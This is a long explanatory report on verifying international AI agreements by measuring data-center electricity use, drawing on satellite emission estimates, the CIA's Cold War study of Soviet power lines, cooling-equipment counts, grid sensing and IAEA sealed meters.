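Suppose a plume 2 km long contains 200 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide and the effective wind speed is 2 metres per second. The gas takes 1,000 seconds to travel the length of the plume, so the plant emits 0.2 tonnes a second, or 720 tonnes an hour. A Chinese coal plant emits roughly 0.8 tonnes per MWh, so this plant would be generating about 900 MW. If the wind speed is actually 3 metres per second, the estimate rises to 1,350 MW. Analysts take the wind speed from weather models because satellites do not measure it at the plant.

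Cusworth, Thorpe and colleagues, in *Two years of satellite-based carbon dioxide emission quantification*, tested this method at more than 30 coal plants in 2021 and 2022. They used OCO-3 and PRISMA, an Italian satellite whose carbon dioxide readings are less precise but whose pixels are only 30 metres wide. Of PRISMA's 314 views of individual plants, 210 were clear enough to use, and 104 showed a plume. OCO-3 made 1,363 maps of power plants between 2019 and 2022, and 139 of them showed plumes.

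The PRISMA estimates differed from American chimney monitors by 27 per cent on average, excluding one estimate that differed by 69 per cent. The 27 per cent figure may be too low, because the researchers chose the settings of their plume-finding software using the same 12 scenes. For OCO-3, the average difference was 30 per cent with the method above and 47 per cent with another common method. Cusworth and colleagues concluded that two years of observations were not enough to estimate a plant's annual emissions to within 15 per cent.

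Their observations at Mundra, on India's west coast, show how much satellite estimates of emissions can differ. Two large coal plants stand there less than 3 km apart, and PRISMA and OCO-3 passed over them within two hours of each other one morning in April 2022. PRISMA's images gave a combined emission rate of 1,600 tonnes an hour, while OCO-3's data gave 3,000 or 5,500, depending on the method. Part of the difference probably came from other chimneys in the area, since OCO-3's large pixels take in everything nearby. PRISMA's images were detailed enough to separate the two plants, and showed about two-thirds of their emissions coming from one of them.

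The method works best at a very large plant with no neighbours. Cusworth and colleagues cite a study of Bełchatów in Poland, Europe's largest coal plant, in which nine OCO-3 estimates of CO2 emissions rose and fell with the plant's reported hourly output.

In China, PRISMA got 19 clear views of four plants, and only five of those views showed plumes. The smallest emission rate it measured anywhere was 190 tonnes an hour, at Baotou in Inner Mongolia, which is about what a coal plant emits when generating 240 MW. A captive coal plant serving the 130 MW site would emit roughly 100 tonnes an hour, so PRISMA would probably miss it.

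### Nitrogen dioxide as a substitute

Burning coal or gas at high temperature also produces nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide. Satellites can detect a plume of nitrogen dioxide much more easily than one of carbon dioxide, because nitrogen dioxide breaks down within hours and its background level is low. The air already contains more than 420 ppm of carbon dioxide, and a power plant adds only a little to that. Europe's TROPOMI instrument, in orbit since 2017, maps nitrogen dioxide over almost the whole world every day.

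Analysts estimate a plant's nitrogen oxide emissions from the shape of the plume, the wind and how quickly the gas breaks down. They then multiply that estimate by the ratio of carbon dioxide to nitrogen oxides expected for that type of plant to get its carbon dioxide emissions. In 2020 Fei Liu and colleagues tried this on eight large, isolated American power plants, using an older satellite instrument. Their carbon dioxide estimates differed from the official measurements by an average of 8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 41 per cent.

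The ratio of emissions to electricity depends on how well the plant cleans its exhaust. If a plant starts removing 90 per cent of its nitrogen oxides instead of 80, its emissions halve. An analyst who didn't know about the change would conclude that the plant was generating half as much electricity. Liu and colleagues took their ratios from American chimney monitors, but a verifier would have no reliable source for a Chinese plant's ratio.

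Nitrogen dioxide is therefore more useful for finding plants than for measuring their output. The image method needs a list of known plants, so it would miss an undeclared captive plant. A steady patch of nitrogen dioxide where the maps show no industry would give analysts a reason to order detailed photographs. Cusworth and colleagues used a list of such hotspots to help choose their targets.

### When satellites disagreed with Chinese monitors

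Researchers have already used satellite data to check official readings from Chinese coal plants. In July 2014 China tightened its sulphur dioxide limits for existing plants, with the strictest limits in certain "key" regions. Monitors in the chimneys automatically reported sulphur dioxide concentrations. In 2018 Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond compared these reports with measurements from a NASA satellite.

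According to the monitors, concentrations fell by about 14 per cent when the new limits took effect. Satellite data broadly supported the reported fall where the limits were less strict, but not in the key regions, where they were strictest. The most obvious explanation is that some plants that couldn't meet the strictest limits falsified their readings or left out the high ones.

The comparison worked because the researchers knew when the incentive to cheat had increased and which plants it affected most. Averaging many plants over many months reduced the satellite's random errors. This gave good evidence about the group but did not prove that any particular plant had cheated. The plants were presumably deceiving Beijing, so Beijing had a reason to welcome the comparison. Still, an outside measurement revealed a discrepancy that automatic monitors reporting to the government had not prevented.

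A verifier could look for the same kind of break in electricity data. If a province's reported coal generation fell just after an AI agreement took effect while the plumes from its coal plants stayed the same, the reported figures would need an explanation.

### The newer satellites

Japan's GOSAT-GW satellite, launched in June 2025, measures carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide together. Its detailed mode maps a strip 90 km wide in pixels of 1 to 3 km. Europe's CO2M satellites will also measure both gases. They are designed to measure carbon dioxide with a precision of 0.7 ppm, in pixels of about 2 by 2 km across a strip at least 250 km wide. Couture, Alvara and colleagues expected the first two to launch in 2026, but by 2025 the European Space Agency was planning for 2027.

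More precise satellites will help, but mostly with large plants. TranSpread's *Scientific argumentation on satellite indicators to further meet Global stocktake requirements* (2025) describes a Chinese Academy of Sciences study of 1,060 American power plants. At a precision of 1 ppm, satellites like OCO-2 could accurately monitor 72 of the plants. At 0.5 ppm, they could monitor 166, which together produced 48 per cent of the emissions. CO2M's precision lies between the two, so a satellite of that kind could accurately monitor fewer than one in five of the plants.

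More frequent passes may matter more than precision. The largest earlier study of individual plants with OCO-2 and OCO-3 averaged 1.4 measurements per plant over four years. For the same plants and period, Couture, Alvara and colleagues averaged 836 estimates from ordinary images. Each CO2M satellite should cover about fifty times as much ground as OCO-2 or OCO-3, which would narrow the gap considerably.

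A verifier would also need to be sure the satellites would keep working. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed to end funding for both OCO missions.

### What satellites miss

All these methods need daylight and fairly clear skies. Parts of southern China are cloudy for weeks in winter, long enough to hide much of a short training run. A host state could also eliminate the vapour at a secret site without attracting much attention, because ordinary plants already do this. Some use dry cooling, which saves water and leaves no plume, and several Chinese cities have told coal plants to remove the white plumes from their chimneys.

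Hydroelectric, nuclear, wind and solar plants burn nothing, so they produce no exhaust to measure. They and other non-thermal sources generated about 40 per cent of China's electricity in 2025. Analysts can estimate solar and wind output from the weather and the amount of equipment, and a nuclear plant gives off heat and often vapour. But it would be hard to tell from orbit whether a large dam was sending an extra 130 MW to one customer.

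Satellites also cannot show who used the electricity, so they cannot detect relabelling. They can expose a false record only if the state has understated generation. The next table shows how much difference this would make, assuming the annual error of 0.14 found for Indian plants is typical.

| Load left out of the generation records | Plants supplying it | Understatement of capacity factor | Size in typical errors |
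|---|---|---|---|
| 130 MW | One 2,000 MW station | 0.065 | 0.5 |
| 130 MW | One 200 MW captive plant | 0.65 | 4.6 |
| 1 GW | One 2,000 MW station | 0.50 | 3.6 |
| 1 GW | Twenty 2,000 MW stations | 0.025 | 0.2 |

The second row is probably optimistic, because the models' training data included only plants of at least 500 MW. The last row shows that officials can defeat the method by spreading the understatement over many stations.

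### Catching an "idle" plant

Satellites are most useful when the official records say that a plant is not running. This could easily happen in China, which has spare coal plants. The verifier would only have to determine whether the plant was on, not estimate how much it was producing.

The models are better at this simpler question. With images from PlanetScope or Sentinel-2, the cooling-tower models scored 0.93 to 0.96 on plants from the training set, on the same scale as before. They scored only 0.74 to 0.78 on other plants, so a verifier shouldn't rely on the software alone. But if 200 plants were officially idle and the software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them, analysts would have only ten false alarms to check by eye.

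Repeated images make a missed plant less likely. If a satellite shows a running plant's plume in half of its clear views, as PRISMA did on average, the chance of seeing no plume in five clear views is about 3 per cent, assuming the views are independent. They often aren't, since the same dry weather or dry cooling could hide the plume every time.

A clear plume is strong evidence that a plant is running, but a missing plume is only weak evidence that it is idle. If a plant has a plume but the records show no output, the operator might be testing equipment or heating a nearby town. However, a test should end within days, and a heating plant should stop in summer. If the plant burns coal for months with no recorded output, the verifier would be justified in asking a formal question and requesting a visit. While waiting for an answer, the verifier could follow the power lines from the plant.

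## What can outsiders learn by watching power lines, substations and data centers?

In the late 1950s, American intelligence analysts estimated how much electricity secret Soviet nuclear plants in the Urals were using, with no help from the Soviet government. The plants made plutonium and enriched uranium for bombs. The fullest account is Henry Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*, an article the CIA declassified in 1994.

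### The control room in the magazine

In August 1958 Charles Reeves, an engineer working with the CIA's nuclear analysts, showed Lowenhaupt a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. It showed the control room in Sverdlovsk from which dispatchers ran the Urals grid. Reeves had worked in a similar room at Boston Edison and could see that the wall diagram showed power plants, lines and substations. Someone had taped over the names and meters.

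The CIA wanted to know the power supply to the Soviet plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk because it indicated how much uranium the Soviets could enrich. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, and the output of such a plant is proportional to the power it uses. CIA economists were working on the same problem by estimating how much electricity the region generated and subtracting what its towns and ordinary factories used. Managers doubted that either method would give a reliable figure.

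At first Reeves could not tell which way was north on the diagram, what the dots meant or how much of the region it covered. Then he recognised one long panel as the Kama hydroelectric station, because a Soviet trade journal had printed the layout of its connections. According to Soviet publications, two 220-kilovolt (kV) lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could identify that substation and work outward from it. The panels he matched to two of the region's other plants had five and eight dots, the same as the numbers of generators British visitors had reported there.

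The nuclear sites stood out because they had large substations that no city needed. Working out the rest took five months. Reeves recalled using 103 items from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Camera balloons that had drifted across the Soviet Union supplied pictures of the forest clearings where power lines ran.

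The magazine had cropped one important power line out of the picture. A Soviet book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals said that the line ran 102 miles from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk instead.

By April 1959 he had estimates for three sites, and a U-2 spy plane photographed two of them that July.

| Site | Reeves's estimate | What the U-2 photographs showed |
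|---|---|---|
| Verkh-Neyvinsk (enriched uranium) | 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15% | Estimate about 10% too high |
| Kyshtym (plutonium) | 150 MW, plus or minus 30% | Nothing, because of cloud |
| Nizhnyaya Tura (purpose unknown) | Up to 100 MW | Substations as expected, at a site that made and stored nuclear weapons |

Lowenhaupt worked on the problem himself, and in his article he celebrates a success. The 10 per cent error figure also comes from a closer study of lines and substations, not from a meter, so nobody outside the Soviet Union knew the true load. Still, two quite different sources agreed closely. The Nizhnyaya Tura result is a warning, because Reeves estimated the power supply correctly but did not learn what the site did.

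### From megawatts to uranium

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). American diffusion plants used roughly 2,400 kWh per SWU, and a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 200 SWU. At those rates, a year at 1,000 MW would have produced about 18 tonnes:

- 1,000 MW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 billion kWh
- 8.76 billion kWh ÷ 2,400 kWh per SWU = 3.65 million SWU
- 3.65 million SWU ÷ 200 SWU per kilogram ≈ 18,000 kg

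If the Soviet plant needed 50 per cent more electricity per SWU, it would have made only 12 tonnes. The CIA could not determine the plant's efficiency from outside. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, reports that by 1965 American analysts had reasonably accurate estimates of the power going into the diffusion plants, but very uncertain estimates of their efficiency and therefore their output.

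American analysts also missed the Soviet shift to centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it and need far less electricity. A modern centrifuge plant uses about 50 kWh per SWU, so it could produce the same 3.65 million SWU a year on 21 MW. In a 1964 estimate, the analysts judged significant Soviet production by centrifuge unlikely. According to Bukharin, a pilot centrifuge plant had been running since 1957 at Novouralsk, which the CIA called Verkh-Neyvinsk, and a full industrial plant was complete there by 1964.

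AI has the same problem in a milder form. Newer chips do more computing per megawatt, but at the 1.6-fold annual improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite, they would take about eight years to become 50 times as efficient. Companies also advertise new chips, whereas the Soviet Union kept its centrifuges secret for decades.

### Do AI sites meet the same conditions?

Reeves's method worked because the diffusion plants were enormous, stayed in one place and took their power through overhead lines. A frontier AI site also needs hundreds of megawatts and is hard to move. Most such sites have visible power lines, although a captive power plant can replace some of the lines, and a developer can divide a training run among smaller sites. An AI site in steady use also runs day and night, like a diffusion plant, so its maximum load is fairly close to its average.

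The biggest difference is the size of the surrounding grid. The National Photographic Interpretation Center, the American agency that studied spy photographs, put the Ural region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW in *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961). By Reeves's estimate, Verkh-Neyvinsk alone took about 15 per cent of that. The 130 MW site would take about 0.004 per cent of the capacity in State Grid's territory. The economists' subtraction could work in the Urals because the missing load was large, but it would not work for one data center in China.

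The analysts also knew roughly where to look. A U-2 took its best pictures in a band only five miles wide, so someone had to choose the target first. Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods* describes how a German tailor, a former prisoner of war, remembered where 12,000 convicts had gone to work at a suspected site near Tomsk, in Siberia. A fur hat from the town carried traces of slightly enriched uranium. The plane then found a diffusion plant about a sixth the size of the one at Oak Ridge. The Oak Ridge plant drew about 2,000 MW, so the Tomsk plant needed some 330 MW if power rose in step with size. The photographs could not show how long the Tomsk plant had been running, but analysts learned that from a defector.

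A verifier today can photograph far more ground, but interpreting each picture still takes time. Reeves took eight months to get from the magazine to his estimate, while a training run may last three months.

### Counting the fans

Analysts can now estimate a data center's power by looking at the machines that remove its heat, without tracing any power lines. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, these machines are conspicuous at AI sites because the chips produce so much heat. One rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips uses more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Liquid carries the heat out of the racks, and large machines outside the building release it into the air.

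Epoch AI, a research institute, measures those machines in satellite and aerial images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the steps:

1. Analysts identify the type of cooling. Evaporative cooling towers have a few large fans, while air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small ones.
2. They count the units and the fans, and measure the fans' diameter or the floor space of each unit.
3. A statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into the heat each unit can remove.
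4. Multiplying by the number of units and dividing by an allowance for heat from other equipment gives the power of the computing equipment, or IT power.
5. Multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, or 1.4 for others, gives the power of the whole site.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these figures, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The towers' water flow, as listed in a permit, converts to about 212 MW.

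Most estimates are less exact. Depending on how the owner runs the equipment, its real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, such as one calculated from a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. The model may be less accurate than this range suggests, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same comparisons. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that about 80 per cent of estimates will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity. For an estimate of 130 MW, this means between 93 and 182 MW.

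Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When analysts applied the cooling-tower model to air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 GW, far more than a building of that size could use. The model also does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

Other evidence narrows the range. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They ran from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. But some of the estimates came from company reports, which a verifier in a secretive host state might not have or believe.

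The method has produced figures for China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents as of November 2026. The estimate draws on satellite images and the cooling model, but also on Huawei's own disclosures. It implies about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling, well above what an H100 needs, because Epoch AI believes the site uses Huawei's less efficient Ascend chips. If the site secretly held H100s instead, the same cooling equipment could support nearly twice as much computing.

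Cooling equipment is the best outside evidence against relabelling. If officials list the 130 MW site as an aluminium smelter, images could show that the label is false, since smelters don't have long rows of chillers. A data center needs this equipment whether its electricity comes from the public grid or a captive plant, so the chillers would be there even if officials left the site out of the records. The evidence would be weaker for a data hall inside a real factory with its own cooling machinery.

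A determined state can design its sites to avoid visible signs. According to a letter that Bukharin quotes, the physicist Igor Kurchatov urged Soviet leaders in 1945 to build their first plutonium plant beside a lake, because steam from cooling towers would have revealed it. But by 1965 American analysts had identified the plant and every other Soviet site that made bomb material.

### Checking a company's announcements

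Satellite images are particularly good at showing when construction happened. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by Khazna, the company building it. Khazna said in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image taken the day before confirmed this.

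On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. But a picture from 3 April showed bare earth where workers had not yet laid the foundations, and in August the steel seemed to be only nearing completion. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had first promised to have the site operating by the third quarter of 2025, but had already changed this to a first phase due in December 2026, which fits the images much better.

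A verifier could check a host state's declarations in the same way. If a government declared that a site had stopped growing, new roofs or rows of chillers would contradict it, and free images with 10-metre pixels would often be enough to show the change. Images taken during construction, before the roof goes on, may even show where the rows of racks will go.

Analysts probably can't find data centers without a lead, according to the Federation of American Scientists study, since many look like any other large building. Epoch AI usually starts with a news report, a company statement or a permit. Its analysts found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon had data centers there, and confirmed the find by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible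 range of 30 to 78 per cent. That is up from 15 per cent a year earlier, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The database leaves out some older and smaller sites on purpose, but most owners of the sites it has missed were presumably not trying to hide them.

Software might do the first search for data centers. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tried an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures by whether they show a data center. In a small sample, it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below. A program with a 50 per cent chance of spotting each small site would miss all four only about 6 per cent of the time, so the failure is fairly good evidence of a real weakness. The success with larger sites is harder to judge, because a program that found 20 out of 20 could still miss about one in seven in a larger sample.

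False alarms would matter more in a national search. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so if a program examined each square kilometre separately and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have about 9,600 false alarms to check. One set of commercial images of the whole country would cost about $144 million at $15 per square kilometre, the lowest price in the Federation of American Scientists study. A government with its own satellites would pay less, and searching only near large substations could cut the cost in either case.

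### The most a site could draw

Substations and lines limit how much power can reach a site from the grid. For a three-phase line, the kind that carries nearly all bulk power, the maximum is:

- maximum power = √3 × voltage × maximum current

Analysts can often estimate a power line's voltage from a photograph, because higher voltages need longer insulators, taller towers and wider clearings. The maximum current depends on how thick the wires are and how hot they can safely get. The table uses plausible currents for short lines. Long lines carry less because their voltage becomes hard to control.

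| Line voltage | Assumed maximum current | Maximum power of one circuit | H100s it could supply, at 1.3 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 kV | 400 amperes | 24 MW | 19,000 |
| 110 kV | 600 amperes | 114 MW | 88,000 |
| 220 kV | 1,000 amperes | 381 MW | 293,000 |
| 500 kV | 3,000 amperes | 2,600 MW | 2 million |

A new 220 kV line to a supposed warehouse would be suspicious, while a site with only one 35 kV line could not run 100,000 H100s on grid power. To put an upper limit on the whole site's power supply, the verifier also has to count any generators on the property and look for underground cables.

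Getting the voltage wrong distorts the result badly. Even the National Photographic Interpretation Center had to correct its 1961 map, which showed a planned 220 kV line as 400 or 500 kV.

At a substation, transformers are usually the easiest equipment to interpret, since larger ones generally handle more power. For xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, for example, the city's utility had published an annotated image that listed one substation's capacity as 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists study found a third substation of about the same size and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which matched the extra power xAI had requested. The inference was sound, but it depended on the utility's figure for the other substation. Substations in China are also harder to read from above because, as Epoch AI notes, a building often covers them.

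Maximum capacity can be well above actual use. Engineers normally install spare equipment so that a site keeps running if one transformer fails. The 130 MW site might have three transformers rated at 80 MW each, so that any two could carry the load. An analyst who added up the ratings would get 240 MW, nearly twice the real figure. Owners also build for later growth, and a substation beside a data center may serve its neighbours too.

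The Urals case shows the same gap between what the lines could carry and what the plant used. Seven 110 kV lines and three 220 kV lines ran to Verkh-Neyvinsk. If each could carry 600 amperes, their combined limit was about 1,490 MW, while the plant probably used around 900 MW. Reeves got much closer to the plant's actual use because he calculated how power would divide among the lines, given the output of the power plants at the other end, instead of just adding up their limits.

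Thermal imaging can show whether a finished site is in use. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone flight over a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, in March 2026. One 50 MW unit had all its rooftop cooling in place and a reported start date of October 2025, but the thermal images indicated that it was not operating. An estimate based on counting rooftop fans would have wrongly included that 50 MW.

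A foreign verifier could not fly a drone over a host state, but thermal satellites are improving. SatVu, a British company, released a thermal image of a Texas cryptocurrency mine with 3.5-metre pixels, which it says shows heat at the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards (Lagonsin 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). The company launched another thermal satellite in March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips inside run constantly. Nobody seems to have published a test of how accurately a thermal image can measure a data center's load, so for now these images are better evidence that a site is running than of how much power it uses.

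### Sensing the grid from a wall socket

Outsiders can also measure the electricity itself some distance from a site. Frequency is the easiest quantity to record. It is nominally 50 hertz (cycles per second) in China and 60 in North America, and it is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid. When customers suddenly use less power, generators speed up slightly and the frequency rises. The University of Tennessee's FNET/GridEye network has sensors that plug into ordinary sockets and use satellite clocks to time these changes. A disturbance reaches nearby sensors first, so the researchers can estimate where a large power plant has failed.

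Data centers have caused disturbances large enough to see in the grid's frequency. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led dozens of them to switch to backup power at about the same time. The grid lost roughly 1,500 MW of load, and the frequency rose to about 60.047 hertz. At that rate, switching off the 130 MW site would move the frequency by about 0.004 hertz, and normal fluctuations are several times larger. A site that runs steadily does not show up in the frequency, because the operator has already adjusted generation to match it.

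Training can make a site's load less steady because thousands of chips compute together, then pause together to exchange data or save their progress. Meta reported that these pauses changed the power draw by tens of megawatts while it trained Llama 3. A sensor close to the site might detect this pattern in the local voltage. But the swings can damage equipment and disturb other customers, so operators have good reasons to smooth them out, and the pattern may disappear even if nobody is trying to hide it.

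Voltage distortion is the other signal outsiders might use. Grid voltage should rise and fall in a smooth wave, but many electronic power supplies draw current unevenly and add ripples at multiples of the grid frequency. In a December 2024 Bloomberg analysis of data from home sensors made by the American company Whisker Labs, more than three-quarters of the most distorted readings came from within 50 miles of significant data-center activity. ComEd, Chicago's electric utility, questioned Whisker Labs' data and assumptions.

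Even if the readings are right, they do not give verifiers a way to find data centers. A circle with a radius of 50 miles covers more than 20,000 square kilometres and, in much of the United States, contains many factories, solar panels and car chargers that can also distort the voltage. Bloomberg started with known data centers and looked for distortion near them. A verifier would have to do the reverse, and no published test seems to have used distortion to locate an unknown data center.

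The American sensors also depend on thousands of households plugging them in and sending the readings to a company. In China, a foreign verifier would have few places to put sensors beyond its embassy and consulates. The United States has no consulate in the data-center hubs of Hohhot, Ulanqab and Gui'an, and distortion fades with distance as the power passes through transformers. The host state could also ban private sensors. In 2012 a Chinese official told foreign embassies to stop publishing air-quality readings from equipment on their own grounds.

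Grid frequency is easier to measure, since a recorder plugged into one socket in Beijing would cover the whole grid that serves the city. The verifier could compare its recording with the grid operator's logs and detect fabricated ones. But an operator could attach false load figures to a genuine frequency record, and the comparison would not expose them. Off-site sensing therefore adds very little in a country that controls where the sensors go.

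### With no official records at all

If the host state publishes nothing and allows no sensors, a verifier with good satellites could still establish when a large building went up, whether it has the cooling of a data center, roughly how much power that cooling could support, and perhaps whether the site is warm. It could not learn who is using the chips or for what. Scher and Thiergart think a verifier is unlikely even to be able to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds by satellite.

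This is enough to catch a large understatement at a known site. Suppose a government declares 20 MW and a verifier estimates 130 MW from the cooling. Even if that estimate were twice the true load, the site would be drawing 65 MW, more than three times the declared figure. A declaration of 100 MW, however, would fall within the same margin of error. The verifier would also have to allow for spare cooling, since an owner can truthfully declare a low load at a site with room to grow.

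Finding no suspicious site is weak evidence that none exists. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which its authors thought was probably too low, partly because it missed Chinese sites. There are many thousands of data centers below 10 MW, and Clymer's program identified none of those it was shown. Cameras fail for underground sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten point to instruments that detect vibration and other physical traces. An underground site would also have to release its heat somewhere.

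*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers satellite and infrared images most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. The Urals analysts could not ask for an inspection. In 1961 the National Photographic Interpretation Center traced two probable 110 kV lines until they disappeared under cloud near the small town of Arti, where its maps showed no industry that would need them. It had also searched the cloud-free ground south of Sverdlovsk for new factories that might explain the region's large power supply, and found none. The Center could only mark Arti for another look, whereas a verifier with treaty rights could ask to see what was at the end of the lines.

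## Could inspectors install meters that the host state cannot falsify?

An inspector who visits a site for one day cannot tell what it does during the rest of the year. Continuous monitoring requires a sealed instrument, a measuring device that inspectors install in a host-state facility and that is designed to show whether anyone has opened or altered it. No agreement yet requires one at a data center, but the IAEA has long used them in nuclear plants. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) reports more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

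### How the IAEA protects a reading

The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes the usual arrangement, in which sensors send readings to a sealed cabinet that holds a computer and a backup power supply. Before installation, staff test the whole system on simulated signals for at least 90 days, about as long as it must run between visits, so that faulty parts fail while they are still easy to fix.

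Seals show whether someone has been inside an enclosure, but they do not keep anyone out. The most common kind is a metal cap with unique markings on its inner surface, which the agency records before issuing it. On the next visit, an inspector replaces the cap and takes the old one to Vienna, where staff compare its markings with the record. Another kind, the COBRA seal, contains a bundle of optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of them at random, so nobody can choose the pattern of light they produce. Inspectors photograph the pattern and check the seal against the photograph when they return.

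A digital signature protects each reading after it leaves the cabinet. The instrument holds a secret key, a long number that never leaves the enclosure, and combines it with each reading to produce a short code. If anyone changes a digit of the reading, the code no longer matches. The instrument also adds the time, so the host cannot pass off an old reading as a new one. The agency's newer cameras protect the key with an active tamper mechanism, which is a type of device that usually erases the key when someone breaks in.

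Instruments with a remote connection also report their battery level, temperature and any signs of tampering. Staff normally review this data every day. The IAEA keeps some of these reports secret until a technician can visit, because a host that knew the backup battery had failed would know when to cut the power.

A valid signature proves only that the reading came from the instrument. If the host routes material around the sensor, the reading will be authentic but misleading. The agency therefore often covers the places where material could leave with two devices that fail in different ways, such as a seal and a camera. Inspectors also return repeatedly to check that the sensors still measure what they should.

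### Measuring a reactor's heat

The IAEA's power monitor for research reactors is the closest existing device to a data-center meter. A running reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, and the amount rises with the heat it produces. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. Running at 25 MW all year, it would make 8.2 kg, just over the agency's 8 kg threshold for a bomb. This is probably why the agency long concentrated on reactors above 25 MW, as reported in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors* (Reid, Budlong-Sylvester and Anzelon, 2016).

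An operator could hide plutonium production by running the reactor for more hours than declared. It could also exceed the official power rating, since many reactors have large safety margins. The monitor checks for both by measuring the water that cools the reactor:

- heat output = water flow × heat capacity of water × rise in temperature

If 240 kg of water passes through a reactor every second and warms by 10 °C, the reactor is producing about 10 MW. Adding up the monitor's readings gives the total energy, which sets an upper limit on the plutonium the reactor could have produced. If the power is above a certain threshold, an inspector investigates. IAEA Bulletin's *Verifying the Research* explains that the agency can also read the monitor remotely and adjust how often inspectors visit.

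The monitor cannot show what the operator has placed beside the reactor core. Reid and colleagues point out that research reactors have many openings for inserting materials, and that inspectors cannot seal the ones in regular use. Between 1991 and 2010 the UN Security Council received reports of six countries breaking their safeguards agreements, and many of those cases involved misuse of research reactors.

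### The enrichment monitor in Iran

In a 2015 agreement with six countries and the European Union, Iran promised not to enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons need about 90 per cent. Inspectors used to ship samples of the uranium gas to Austria and wait three weeks or longer for a result. In January 2016 the IAEA introduced a monitor at the Natanz enrichment plant that continuously measures the gas's enrichment as it flows through a pipe.

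A crystal on the outside of the pipe detects gamma rays from uranium-235. Pressure and temperature sensors determine how much uranium the pipe contains in total:

- enrichment = uranium-235 in the pipe ÷ all uranium in the pipe

Every part of the monitor sits in a sealed box, and protective tubing covers the cables between boxes. A special paint shows any attempt to get in. The monitor can run on batteries and encrypts the results it sends. Inspectors still take some samples because laboratory analysis is more precise, and a host that had fooled the monitor would have to fool the laboratory too.

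According to the U.S. Department of Energy, engineers first developed the device for a U.S.-Russian agreement to dilute weapons-grade uranium. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026) has since built a prototype of a more accurate successor.

### What the host has to fear

A sealed box that sends coded messages to a foreign government could also be a listening device. A state may therefore believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance makes it less secure, which Harack, Trager and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. At a data center, the host would worry about exposing the models and code on the chips. A slow electricity meter at the edge of the property reveals almost nothing about them, but one that takes thousands of readings a second might show when a training run starts, pauses and saves its progress.

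The simplest way to protect the host's secrets is to use an instrument that can measure very little. An older enrichment monitor sent the IAEA messages twice a day that showed only whether the uranium was still low-enriched. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar solution for the 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked alike from outside, so inspectors used a neutron detector to tell them apart without having to open the missile or see how its warheads worked.

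A data-center meter could report one total per hour, or only whether the load had gone above 20 MW. The host would probably want a physical filter to remove fast changes before they reach the meter's computer, because its engineers can test a filter on a bench, whereas someone might later change software that did the same job.

Both sides would also have to trust the hardware, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes devices that the two governments vet together. The governments could agree on the drawings, use simple components and let each other's engineers read the code. Harack and colleagues think specialised verification hardware for data centers could be ready after a few years of serious work. This hardware includes devices for checking computations, which are much more complicated than power meters.

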